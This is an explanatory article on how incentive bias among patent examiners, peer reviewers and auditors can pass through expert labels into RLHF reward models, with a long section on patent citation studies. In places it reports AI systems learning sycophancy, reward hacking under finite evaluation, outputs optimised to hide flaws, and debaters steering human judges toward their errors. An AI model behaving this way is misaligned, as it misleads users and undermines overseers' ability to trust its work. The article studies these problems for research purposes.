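# What the biases of patent examiners, peer reviewers and auditors teach about training AI on expert feedback

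## Expert labels and the institutions that produce them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems need people to judge which outputs are good. When the outputs are legal analysis, medical advice, computer code or research, those people have to be experts. An expert label is an expert's recorded judgment, such as a score, a choice between two answers, a citation or an approval. Developers use expert labels to train and test models, so errors in the labels can pass into the models.

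Experts also have pay, deadlines and careers to consider, and each of these can lead them to a different judgment than they would otherwise reach. Incentive bias is the systematic error that results. Economists and computer scientists have measured it for decades in professions much older than AI labelling, including patent examination, scientific peer review and auditing.

### From a judgment to a training signal

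A language model first learns to predict the next words of a text, and at that stage it tends to reproduce whatever its training data contained, including harmful material. Developers then adjust it with preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps. First, people rank several outputs by some criterion. Second, the developer combines the rankings when several people judged the same output, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including those no person has seen. Finally, the developer uses those scores to adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

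In the most common set-up an expert sees two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and picks the better one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that the expert picks y₁:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The developer adjusts r until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to increase r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The penalty limits how far the model can change to raise its score,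 but it does not correct the score itself, which comes from the labels.

Coyne argues that labels serve different purposes in different projects. In some, labellers extend the developer's own preferences to new cases. In others, they supply evidence about a fact or exercise a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Expert labels are mostly evidence, since a developer hires a cardiologist for knowledge that the developer lacks. That lack of knowledge makes the labels hard to check. Coyne describes two common checks: comparing labels with answers the developer has written, and measuring how often labellers agree with one another. But the developer may not know enough to write the answers. Agreement also rises when all the experts make the same mistake, and experts working under the same deadline and pay rule have a reason to do so.

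Developers have handed part of this work to AI. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model ranks outputs by written principles, but people still choose the principles. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgments at every stage of the process, from curating data to auditing finished systems.

### Scalable oversight

Some work is too long or too difficult for a person to judge unaided. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. The term also covers the proposed solutions. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, most of these methods reduce a hard problem to easier ones that people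 can judge reliably.

Of these methods, debate has the most developed theory. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, repeatedly narrowing their dispute to a smaller sub-problem until what remains is small enough for a person to settle. The human judge rules only on that last question, and the ruling determines which system earns the reward. Recursive reward modelling instead stacks reward models so that each supervises the one below, but the stack is still "ultimately grounded in human judgement" (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

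Current methods still rely on human judgment, but on smaller questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that they assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among the key assumptions of their argument. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the difficulty as a dependency trap, in which people want AI help where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable but need human judgment to know whether to trust that help.

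UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a debate as a branching tree with human answers at its tips. Asking a question repeatedly can correct for random errors in those answers, but if people are consistently wrong about something, they will give the same wrong answer again, and the method has to reach its conclusion through other questions. One possible fix is to assume that people err on at most a small fraction of questions, without knowing which ones. But trained debaters influence which questions reach the human and may steer towards the ones people get wrong, in which case an error rate measured on ordinary questions guarantees little.

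Human judges can still be right where an AI model is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 safety-related items. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. The scores were close partly because the researchers wanted tasks on which both make mistakes. But the mistakes differed, and on 12.7 percent of items the raters were right and the model was wrong. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy was 36.7 percent without a shortlist of AI-generated answers and 20.6 percent with one. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that AI help can make human judgments less independent, and therefore less useful.

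Scalable oversight remains mostly a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Researchers in the field take human error seriously. The UK AISI agenda mentions limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, and Voudouris and colleagues add contested values and limited expertise. Neither list includes the judge's incentives to give one answer rather than another.

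### Three gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is an expert whose judgment decides whether something passes.

Patent examiners decide whether an inventor gets the right to exclude others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) employed 8,944 of them in late 2024, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An examiner checks that the law allows patents on that kind of invention, that the invention is new and not obvious, and that the application describes it clearly. To do this, examiners search the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications, and on the average patent, they add most of the citations. They have about 20 hours per application. Fees from applicants and other users fund the office, as its former director told Congress in *Written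 Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026), but an examiner's pay depends on the office, not on any one applicant. The office measures output in "counts", with 1.25 for a first decision and at most 0.5 for a later one. GAO found bonuses for output and timeliness but none for quality. Under the fiscal year 2026 rules, described in USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), an examiner who produces less than 90 percent of the assigned output gets an "unacceptable" rating for production. A supervisor who finds a clear error can include it in the error rate used for the examiner's rating or offer coaching instead. Applicants and rivals can also challenge a decision before an appeal board or in court, but the error rate comes from the supervisor's reviews, not from those rulings.

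In computer science, a conference paper counts for as much as a journal article does in other fields. Several reviewers read each submission, write comments and give it a score. A more senior researcher weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Conferences seldom pay reviewers, but may give them free registration or name them as outstanding reviewers. Some conferences require people who submit papers to review as well, so many reviewers have papers of their own in the same competition. Authors do not learn who reviewed their papers, and reviewers rarely face consequences for rejecting an important paper or accepting a false one. Some conferences now penalise careless or missing reviews, in the worst cases by rejecting the reviewer's own submissions, but these penalties do not cover careful reviews that reach the wrong conclusion.

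Third-party auditors check whether an organisation's statements about itself are accurate. Financial auditors examine a company's accounts, and environmental auditors measure a factory's air pollution. Regulators, lenders and investors rely on their verdicts. Yet the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did until a field experiment changed the rules for some of them. An auditor known to be strict may lose clients, but one who approves false figures risks a lawsuit, the loss of a licence or the end of the business, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its client Enron collapsed. Auditors face these penalties only if somebody discovers the error, while they collect the client's fee every year.

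### Noise, incentive bias and ignorance

Patent examination offers an example of each of the main ways in which an expert label can go wrong.

Suppose one examiner allows a patent and another rejects a nearly identical application. If some examiners are too lenient and others too strict, such differences are noise, and the average of many examiners' verdicts would be close to the right answer. The USPTO has started a programme aimed at the areas where its statistics deviate most, on the principle that similar applications should be treated comparably whoever examines them.

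Suppose an applicant responds to a rejection by rewriting every claim, making it in effect a new application. The examiner earns much less credit for the second reading than for the first. One examiner told GAO that the allotted time was four hours, too little to examine everything again. If the examiner lets the new claims through to save time, the error is incentive bias. Colleagues work under the same credits, so a dozen of them would tend to err in the same direction, and averaging their decisions would not remove the error.

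Ignorance is another source of error. Another examiner told GAO that technologies such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, now important in the field, were not prevalent when the examiner earned a degree. A bonus for accuracy would not supply the missing knowledge, though training or a better-matched colleague might. Output goals can also contribute to ignorance, since examiners complained that the office gives them too little time to learn about new technologies. Changing the incentive while the expert's knowledge stays the same helps distinguish errors caused by incentives from those caused by ignorance. If the errors change, the incentive was behind at least some of them.

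Some systematic errors come from neither incentives nor ignorance. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, participants checked an AI system's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This looks like a flaw in reasoning, and changing how people are paid might not fix it.

### What gatekeepers can show about labellers

Patent examiners, peer reviewers and auditors are useful to study because they are real experts doing their normal work, and because they leave records. Patent files are largely public, and the machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Other people often judge the same item later, so researchers can compare the verdicts. About 40 percent of the patents that end in a court ruling on validity are ruled invalid, according to a study that GAO cites, but weak patents may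 be more likely to reach court, so this figure may not apply to patents in general.

The incentives are also on record, and sometimes they change on a known date. For fiscal year 2026, the USPTO raised the output required for a "fully successful" production rating from 95 to 100 percent of the assigned goal, and raised the goal itself by about 7 percent for examiners in the highest grade. A researcher can compare the same examiners' decisions before and after such a change, but this is seldom a clean experiment. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that the office also cut training and expanded its AI search tools as part of the same effort to reduce its backlog, and that the share of examiners leaving each year had risen from 2.9 percent in 2020 to 7.6 percent in 2025. Decisions may shift because examiners behave differently or because different examiners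 remain.

Paid labellers differ from gatekeepers in ways that limit the comparison. Gatekeepers decide about property rights, careers and whether a factory may keep running, so the people they judge have strong reasons to push back, flatter them or wear them down. A paid labeller usually decides only the label, so no applicant rewrites claims to exhaust the labeller's patience and no client threatens to go elsewhere. Labellers care about their fee and next assignment, which depend on working fast and passing the developer's checks. Findings about deadlines and pay per item therefore seem likelier to apply to them than findings about rivalry or fear of losing a client. Labellers also lack some of the pressures that keep gatekeepers honest, because their professional reputation doesn't depend on the verdict and no court hears appeals against it.

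The effect of a bias also depends on the form of the judgment. Examiners and auditors mostly approve or reject, and an incentive to approve makes them lenient, meaning readier to approve than colleagues who judge comparable items. A labeller who compares two answers must choose one. If leniency raises both scores by the same amount, it cancels out, because the reward-model formula uses the difference between them. A habit of choosing whichever answer is quicker to check still affects that difference, because it favours one answer over the other.

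## Theory: how an incentive enters a label and then a model

One equation can describe a labeller who favours whatever is quicker to check, and most other incentive biases as well. Suppose an expert gives a score y to an item x, such as an AI system's answer to a medical question:

y = q(x) + b·z(x) + e

Here q(x) is the quality that the label's user wants to measure, and z(x) is a feature of the item that affects the expert's payoff, such as how little work it takes to judge. The strength of the incentive is b, and e is noise with mean zero. The expert's ignorance would add another systematic term.

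The following example uses invented numbers. Doctors score answers from 0 to 10 and earn the same fee for each one. They can score some answers from memory (z = 1), while others require a search of the literature (z = 0). Under this fee, doctors give the answers they can score from memory an extra point on average, so b = 1. The noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 2 points.

### Averaging many experts

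The average score from n independent doctors is q(x) + b·z(x) plus the average of their noise. The variance of that average noise is one doctor's variance divided by n, so it falls from 4 with one doctor to 0.04 with a hundred. But b·z(x) stays at one point however many doctors take part, because they all work for the same fee. If their incentives differ, the average effect of those incentives remains.

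Suppose a thorough answer deserves 7 and an easy one 6.5. With the extra point, the easy answer has an expected score of 7.5. Collecting more labels then makes the wrong ranking more likely. If one doctor scores each answer, noise often hides the bias, and the easy answer scores higher about 57 percent of the time. If a hundred doctors score each answer, the easy answer has the higher average score about 96 percent of the time.

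Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, reach the same result for psychological strain instead of pay. They suppose that a fraction f of the labels comes from people under strain, and that strain shifts these people's probability of choosing one answer over another by δ. The probability across all the labels then shifts by f·δ, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce the shift. Shared conditions also make averaging less effective against noise. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments in the same group, they provide only as much independent information as about 48 unconnected raters. These values are illustrative because, according to the paper, nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label for AI developers.

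### What the reward model learns

A reward model fitted to scores learns the average label for each kind of item, which is q(x) + b·z(x). It cannot separate the two parts, because no label measures q(x) alone. A model fitted to experts' choices between two answers has the same problem, because the difference in reward it learns is the difference in quality plus b times the difference in z.

This can happen only if the reward model can detect z in the item, as it can with an answer's length or technical field. The model has no information about whether an expert was hurrying to meet a quota at the end of the month, so the hurry affects which answers it scores higher only if hurried experts favour some feature it can detect.

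Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a version of this for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting the mistake, and averaged the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. If that average is positive and people's choices follow the standard preference formula, a reward model trained on unlimited data gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections. A majority preference for agreement is not enough, because a few pairs in which people strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

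Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of several new responses, agreement rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the others. The labellers behind these reward models may have favoured agreement out of politeness or because they shared the user's mistake, so this is not evidence about pay. But the same algebra applies to any visible feature that labels consistently favour.

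### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a reward model has learned the doctors' average scores exactly, and a language model writes easy and thorough answers equally often. Within each kind, quality varies around the same average with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer generates two answers and keeps the one with the higher score, it is an easy one 63 percent of the time. If the developer picks from 16 answers, the share rises to 86 percent. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is still about 1.6 points better in quality than the average answer, compared with about 1.8 if the reward model had scored quality alone.

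*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a rule for this split. When a score is the sum of quality and an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve, selecting for high scores raises each in proportion to its variance. In the doctors' case, the variance is 1 for quality and 0.25 for b·z, so the rule implies that about four-fifths of any gain in score comes from quality. Doubling the incentive would raise the variance of b·z to 1, and only about half of the gain would then come from quality.

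Under this rule, quality never falls as the score rises, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it eventually fell. They think this happened mainly because optimisation produced outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from. They treated a large reward model's scores as true quality, so their results don't cover the additional error that arises when labels differ from what people want.

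Developers usually retrain the language model on the reward rather than just using it to pick the best of a few answers. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, an extra reward of Δr for one answer multiplies its odds against another by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If a bias raises an expert's probability of choosing one of two equally good answers from 50 to 53 percent, Δr is about 0.12. With an invented λ of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a model that gave the two answers equally often before training now gives the favoured one 77 percent of the time. In practice, training may stop before the shift is this large.

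More data would not necessarily help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the tuned model may move from its starting point. When data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by about 40 percent. They recommend letting K grow with log M. But in their model and experiments, labels err only at random. If the labels share a bias, extra comparisons give a more precise estimate of q + b·z, and a developer who optimises harder because the dataset is larger also selects more strongly for z.

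### Paying for what is measured

Economic theory offers one account of where b comes from. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who divides attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A factory worker paid per piece may produce more pieces of lower quality, or neglect the machines.

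In the simplest version of the model, an hour costs the worker the same effort whichever task it goes to. If an hour of measured work earns extra money and an hour of unmeasured work earns none, the worker moves all the hours to measured work. In a more general version, the worker moves only some of them. If the worker does not mind an uncertain income, the best payment per unit of measured effort is then

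B₁ − s·B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose, with invented values, that B₁ is 4 and B₂ is 6. If an hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best payment is 1, a quarter of what the measured work is worth. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the formula gives −0.8, and the employer does better with no piece rate at all. When the two tasks support each other, s is negative and the best payment rises.

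Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured work, a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of everything else. Their proof assumes people willingly do some work without an incentive. That seems reasonable for many professionals, but someone who does as little as possible would do nothing for a fixed wage. They also suggest separating the tasks, giving the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another. By that logic, a developer could pay some experts per item for routine labels and others a salary for labels that need a long search.

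The theory also applies to the trained model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a robot sent to fetch coffee whose designer also wants it to avoid harming people in the break room. Rewarding the robot only for fetching coffee may make it worse at avoiding that harm. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that a model with limited resources puts too little effort into qualities that its evaluation omits. If the evaluation drives a fraction of the model's behaviour, an omitted quality loses the same fraction of its proper weight, so a hypothetical fraction of 0.4 would leave it with 60 percent. Wang and Huang describe the distortion as unavoidable, but its size depends on that fraction, which a developer would have to estimate by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the evaluation.

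When experts are paid per label and hurry, a model trained on their labels may also miss whatever the labels leave out. Hurrying produces only noise if the experts guess at random, but it produces bias if they all fall back on the same answer, which in many institutions is approval.

### Approval by default

US patent law makes approval the default. The statute's section on novelty begins "A person shall be entitled to a patent unless". *Chapter §7.01 Statutory Basis* explains that this wording puts the initial burden of disproving novelty on the patent office. An examiner who finds no reason to reject an application is supposed to grant it.

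A simple model shows what this does to labels. An item passes unless the expert finds a flaw in it within t hours. While searching, the expert has a constant chance k per hour of finding the flaw. Divide the search into very short steps. The chance of missing the flaw in every step is the product of the chances of missing it in each one, and as the steps shrink this product approaches

P(a flawed item passes) = exp(−kt)

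Let k be 0.1, an invented value. With 20 hours, a flawed item passes with probability exp(−2), or 14 percent. With 10 hours, the probability is exp(−1), or 37 percent.

Suppose that 30 percent of all items have a flaw and that sound items always pass. Cutting the time from 20 hours to 10 raises the approval rate only from 74 to 81 percent, but the share of approved items with a flaw rises from 5 to 14 percent, because every additional approval is a mistake. Frakes and Wasserman find a similar pattern among US patent examiners, who grant more patents after promotions that reduce their time per application. The additional patents are of below-average quality.

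Voting can make this kind of error worse. If a flaw is harder to find, with k = 0.02, one expert with 20 hours misses it 67 percent of the time. If three experts search independently and the majority decides, the flawed item passes 75 percent of the time, because each expert is more likely than not to miss the flaw. If the item is rejected when any one of them finds the flaw, it passes only 30 percent of the time. A developer who keeps the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts can apply this second rule. The rule would help less if all three experts searched the same database in the same way, and it would reject sound items more often if experts sometimes reported flaws that weren't there.

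A reward model trained on such approvals would learn to score highly both items with no flaw and items whose flaw takes a long time to find. In the label equation, z is high for an item whose flaw is well hidden. Optimising against the reward could then make outputs harder to fault without making them more correct.

The expert's incentives enter through t. Suppose an item has a flaw with probability p, the expert gains v from catching it, and each hour of searching costs the expert c. An expert who decides in advance how long to search does best by choosing t so that

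exp(−kt) = c / (p·v·k)

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the expert does not search. Otherwise, doubling the cost of an hour doubles the chance that a flawed item passes, and so does halving the share of flawed items. A self-interested expert therefore searches least where flaws are rarest. Planted items, whose flaws the developer already knows, can raise both the chance of meeting a flaw and the gain from catching one.

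So far we have assumed that the expert reports every flaw found. Schuett (2013), in *Patent quality and incentives at the patent office*, treats honest reporting as a problem separate from search, because an examiner needs a reason to search and also a reason to reveal the evidence. An auditor who fears losing a client has a motive to stay silent. A longer deadline reduces the number of flaws the auditor misses, but if the auditor conceals 10 percent of the flaws found, 10 percent of flawed items pass even with unlimited time.

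### When both sides adapt

In these models only the expert responds to incentives, but in practice the people who submit items do too. *Patent Office in Innovation Policy* (Caillaud and Duchêne, 2009) models companies that decide how much research to do and whether to apply for a patent. Strong applications always succeed, and weak ones are more likely to succeed when the total number of applications is higher, because overloaded examiners miss more prior art. Companies with weak inventions are then more willing to apply, which adds to the overload. For some fees and standards of inventiveness, the model has two equilibria. In one, companies do a lot of research and file only good applications. In the other, they do little research and the office grants bad patents. Small changes in the fee may not move the system from the second equilibrium to the first.

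Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, present a similar model of scientific peer review. Authors choose between research designed to get accepted and exploratory research, whose recognition is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signs of merit such as polished presentation. Either side can use AI for either strategy. Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews using proxies. The extra payoff to an author from choosing acceptance-oriented research is

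α + βy

and the extra payoff to a reviewer from choosing proxies is

γ + κx

When every review is careful, the author's advantage is α, which combines the money or effort saved on research with the difference in the chance of acceptance. β is the increase in that advantage as proxy reviewing spreads. When all authors do exploratory work, the reviewer's advantage from using proxies is γ, the time saved less the personal value of being accurate and any other drawback of a superficial review. If acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers, or papers that take longer to check, κ is positive and careful reviewing becomes more of a sacrifice. A strategy spreads whenever it benefits those who use it more than the alternative would.

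Liu and colleagues illustrate the authors' side with values they chose themselves. Acceptance is worth 1, acceptance-oriented research costs 0.1 and exploratory research costs 0.2.

| Author's strategy | Payoff if all reviews are careful | Payoff if all reviews use proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
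| Advantage of acceptance-oriented | −0.10 | +0.30 |

So α is −0.1 and β is 0.4, and acceptance-oriented research is the better choice for authors once more than a quarter of reviews use proxies. For reviewers, γ is −0.2 and κ is 0.4, so using proxies is the better choice once more than half the authors do acceptance-oriented work.

Two stable outcomes exist when β and κ are positive and each advantage changes sign as the other group changes:

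α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ

The community can end up with all research exploratory and all reviewing careful, or with all research acceptance-oriented and all reviewing based on proxies. Which outcome it reaches depends on where it starts and how quickly researchers and reviewers each adjust.

At the proxy outcome, neither side gains by switching alone. An author who switches to exploratory research loses 0.3, because reviewers still reward the signs of merit that exploratory work tends to lack. A reviewer who switches to careful assessment loses 0.2, because the workload stays high. The author would switch if most reviewers were careful, and the reviewer would switch if most authors did exploratory research. If either group stopped responding to the other, the trap would disappear.

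In the example, both outcomes accept 65 percent of submissions, but the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the proxy outcome. This comparison depends on the assumption that an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the proxy outcome would be better, at 0.78, even though everyone would behave the same way.

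To escape the trap, a conference could pay for careful assessment of more than 75 percent of submissions, or give careful reviewers a reward greater than 0.2. The reward can be temporary if it is large enough and lasts until careful reviewing and exploratory research support each other. All the numbers are illustrative, and the model does not predict outcomes at any particular conference. It also leaves out features of real conferences, such as a limit on the number of accepted papers. When Liu and colleagues added that limit, a community that started near the careful outcome kept careful reviewing, but about a quarter of its authors did acceptance-oriented work.

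Labelling for AI can contain a similar loop, with the language model in the author's role and its labellers in the reviewer's. If training makes outputs longer or harder to check, labellers on a fixed fee have more reason to rely on appearances, and they reward appearances more in the next round. The b in the label equation would then grow with each round of training. This is an analogy, and whether the loop occurs depends on whether harder-to-check outputs change how labellers work.

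### The size of b

None of these models gives the size of b. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the size of their effect in actual training has yet to be measured, and Liu and colleagues chose their payoffs to show the mechanism. Even a strong financial incentive may have little effect on experts who care about getting the answer right. *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* describes a model of patent examiners that includes this motivation alongside their incentives and was estimated from examiners' decisions and the text of 20 million patent claims. Estimating b requires data of this kind, and an estimate for patent examiners may not hold for doctors who score AI answers.

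The label equation does suggest how to measure it. Suppose experts judge the same items under two incentives of strength b₁ and b₀. With enough labels to average out the noise, the difference between the two sets of scores is

(b₁ − b₀)·z(x)

The quality term q(x) drops out, and so does any error from ignorance that both groups share. A researcher can therefore detect the incentive's effect without knowing the right answer, by finding experts who judged the same or comparable items under different incentives.

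## Comparing examiners and applicants who cite for the same patent

Every US patent lists earlier patents and publications on its front page. The applicant supplies some of these references (applicant citations), and the examiner adds others after a search (examiner citations). Since January 2001, the front page has shown which references came from the examiner. Researchers can therefore compare the references that two parties with different incentives chose for the same invention.

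Examiners and applicants also have different duties. Examiners must search for prior art, and they bear the burden of disproving novelty. Applicants must submit any relevant prior art they know of but don't have to search for it, according to the blog post *Do US patent examiners consider applicant-submitted prior art?* (2014). Hiding a relevant document brings harsher penalties than missing it. In *How do I know what you know?* (2004), Alcácer and Gittelman quote a patent attorney who used to be an engineer at IBM. The company's lawyers had warned him that failing to disclose prior art could mean prison for the inventor and disbarment for the attorney. Alcácer and Gittelman point out that this may give inventors a reason not to learn about competitors' patents. But applicants who want a patent that will survive a challenge also have a reason to search widely, and many hire professionals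 to do it.

The label equation can be extended to cover these differences. Let y be the probability that a labeller cites a particular earlier patent x. Once noise averages out, the gap between the examiner (E) and the applicant (A) is

y_E(x) − y_A(x) = [q_E(x) − q_A(x)] + [u_E(x) − u_A(x)] + [b_E·z_E(x) − b_A·z_A(x)]

The q terms differ if the two parties answer different questions. An applicant lists whatever may be relevant, while an examiner looks for whatever counts against a claim. The u terms are errors from ignorance, and the b·z terms are again the effects of incentives. Examiners and applicants may differ in all three, so we can't tell from the gap alone what causes it.

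### Counting the citations

Alcácer and Gittelman collected the front pages of all 442,839 US invention patents granted between January 2001 and late August 2003. These patents cite 5.4 million earlier US patents, about 12 each. According to the text of the 2004 draft, examiners added 40 percent of all citations, but their share of the citations on each patent averaged 67 percent. On about 40 percent of the patents, the examiner added every citation.

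An example with two patents shows how both percentages can be right. One patent has 2 citations, both from the examiner. The other has 18, of which the examiner added 6. Examiners therefore added 8 of the 20 citations, or 40 percent. But their share is 100 percent on the first patent and 33 percent on the second, which averages 67 percent. The 40 percent figure is lower because patents with long lists of applicant citations count for more in the total than in an average that weights every patent equally.

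A developer who builds a training set from citations faces the same choice. If the developer samples citations at random, most of the labels will come from applicants, and applicants with long citation lists will be overrepresented. Sampling patents at random and then drawing one citation from each gives mostly examiners' labels.

The draft's table has slightly different figures, with examiners adding 42 percent of all citations and 63 percent of those on the average patent. The published article, *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows* (2006), gives two-thirds for the average patent and confirms that examiners added every citation on 40 percent of patents. *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009), which covers all patents from 2001 to 2003, gives the same 63 percent average as the draft's table.

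### What each side cites

Alcácer and Gittelman expected inventors to know best what was close to them, such as their own patents, their employer's patents, and recent work in their own region and field. They expected examiners to add the more distant references. To test this, they drew 1,500 patents at random and matched the names, companies and places on each patent with those on the patents it cited. This left 16,089 pairs of a citing and a cited patent.

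They then estimated how each feature of a pair changes the odds that the citation came from the examiner. They held the other measured features constant and gave each citing patent its own baseline. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is more typical of examiner citations, and a ratio below 1 means it is more typical of applicant citations.

| Feature of the cited patent | Applicant citations | Examiner citations | Odds ratio |
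|---|---|---|---|
| From a different country | 34% | 47% | 1.25 |
| From a different state (US inventors only) | 70% | 73% | 1.36 |
| In a different technology class | 49% | 38% | 0.70 |
| Average age relative to the citing patent | 9.8 years | 7.1 years | 0.92 per year |
| From a different company | 89% | 90% | 1.79 |
| Same inventor's name and same area | 2.2% | 3.3% | 2.52 |
| Same inventor's name and same company | 3.9% | 4.6% | 1.92 |

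Applicants did cite closer to home than examiners, but within the United States the differences were only a few percentage points. Alcácer and Gittelman suggest that these differences may be too small to matter economically. When they measured distance in miles, the odds ratio was 1, which they read as no difference between examiners and applicants. But this ratio is per mile and rounded, so a ratio of 1.0001 would also appear as 1, even though it would raise the odds by about 22 percent over 2,000 miles.

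A newer study, *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025), compared applicant and examiner citations within the same patent, using patents from 2001 to 2010. The difference was modest: applicant citations were about 14 percent closer geographically and about 2 percentage points more likely to come from the same country. Among citations within 200 kilometres, however, examiner citations were slightly closer.

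Examiners unexpectedly cited more patents from the invention's own technology class than applicants did. Alcácer and Gittelman think this is mainly because examiners settle an invention's classification while they search for prior art, whereas applicants choose their references before that classification exists. If so, the gap comes from the task and could appear even if neither side knew more than the other or had a reason to distort its list.

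Examiners also cited newer patents than applicants did. The odds ratio of 0.92 per year compounds, so ten additional years cut the odds of an examiner citation by more than half. Alcácer and Gittelman offer no firm explanation. They suggest that applicants and their lawyers may prefer to cite older patents because the owners are less likely to sue, which would be an incentive effect. They also suggest that examiners may be more aware of recent patents, which would be a difference in knowledge.

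As expected, applicants were more likely than examiners to cite their own company's patents, although the raw gap was only one percentage point and the large odds ratio appears only after adjustment. The biggest surprise was that examiners were more likely to cite patents by the same inventor. This difference was not statistically significant when Alcácer and Gittelman matched inventors by name alone, but it became significant when they also required the same company or locations within 100 miles of each other. They found it hard to believe that inventors forget their own patents, and the attorneys they interviewed gave no strong reason for leaving them out. They attributed the omissions to poor patenting practice.

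The odds that a citation came from the examiner rather than the applicant were nearly twice as high if that examiner had handled the cited patent before. This may be because examiners specialise and have handled much of the relevant prior art themselves, but another examiner might still have produced a different list. A developer who treats examiner citations as the correct answer would also teach a model the examiners' habits.

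Examiners and applicants also disagree about which patents are important. Alcácer and Gittelman took the 1,175 patents granted in 1998 that received the most citations between 2001 and August 2003. Of these, 47 percent were in the top 1 percent by applicant citations but not by examiner citations, 24 percent were in the top 1 percent by examiner citations but not by applicant citations, and 17 percent were in both. This choice of sample exaggerates the disagreement, because a patent with few citations from one side needs many from the other to be included. The correlation between the two citation counts was 0.38 among all patents from 1998, but −0.71 for patents from 2003. This may be because examiners notice new patents first and applicants later learn of them from examiners' citations.

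Despite these differences, the 2004 draft concludes that citations still reveal what inventors know, because the law pushes them to disclose it. But the 2006 article warns that conclusions from pooled citations may be biased or appear more statistically significant than they are. If examiners start from the applicant's list, or if lawyers anticipate what examiners will cite, the two sets of citations provide less independent evidence than their combined size suggests. The same problem would arise if AI labellers could see each other's answers.

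### Applicants who miss their own patents

In *When Do Applicants Search for Prior Art?*, Sampat (2010) found that applicants contribute a surprisingly low share of the citations to earlier patents and routinely fail to identify even their own. Applicants are unlikely to omit their own patents out of ignorance, although a large company's lawyers may not know everything the company owns.

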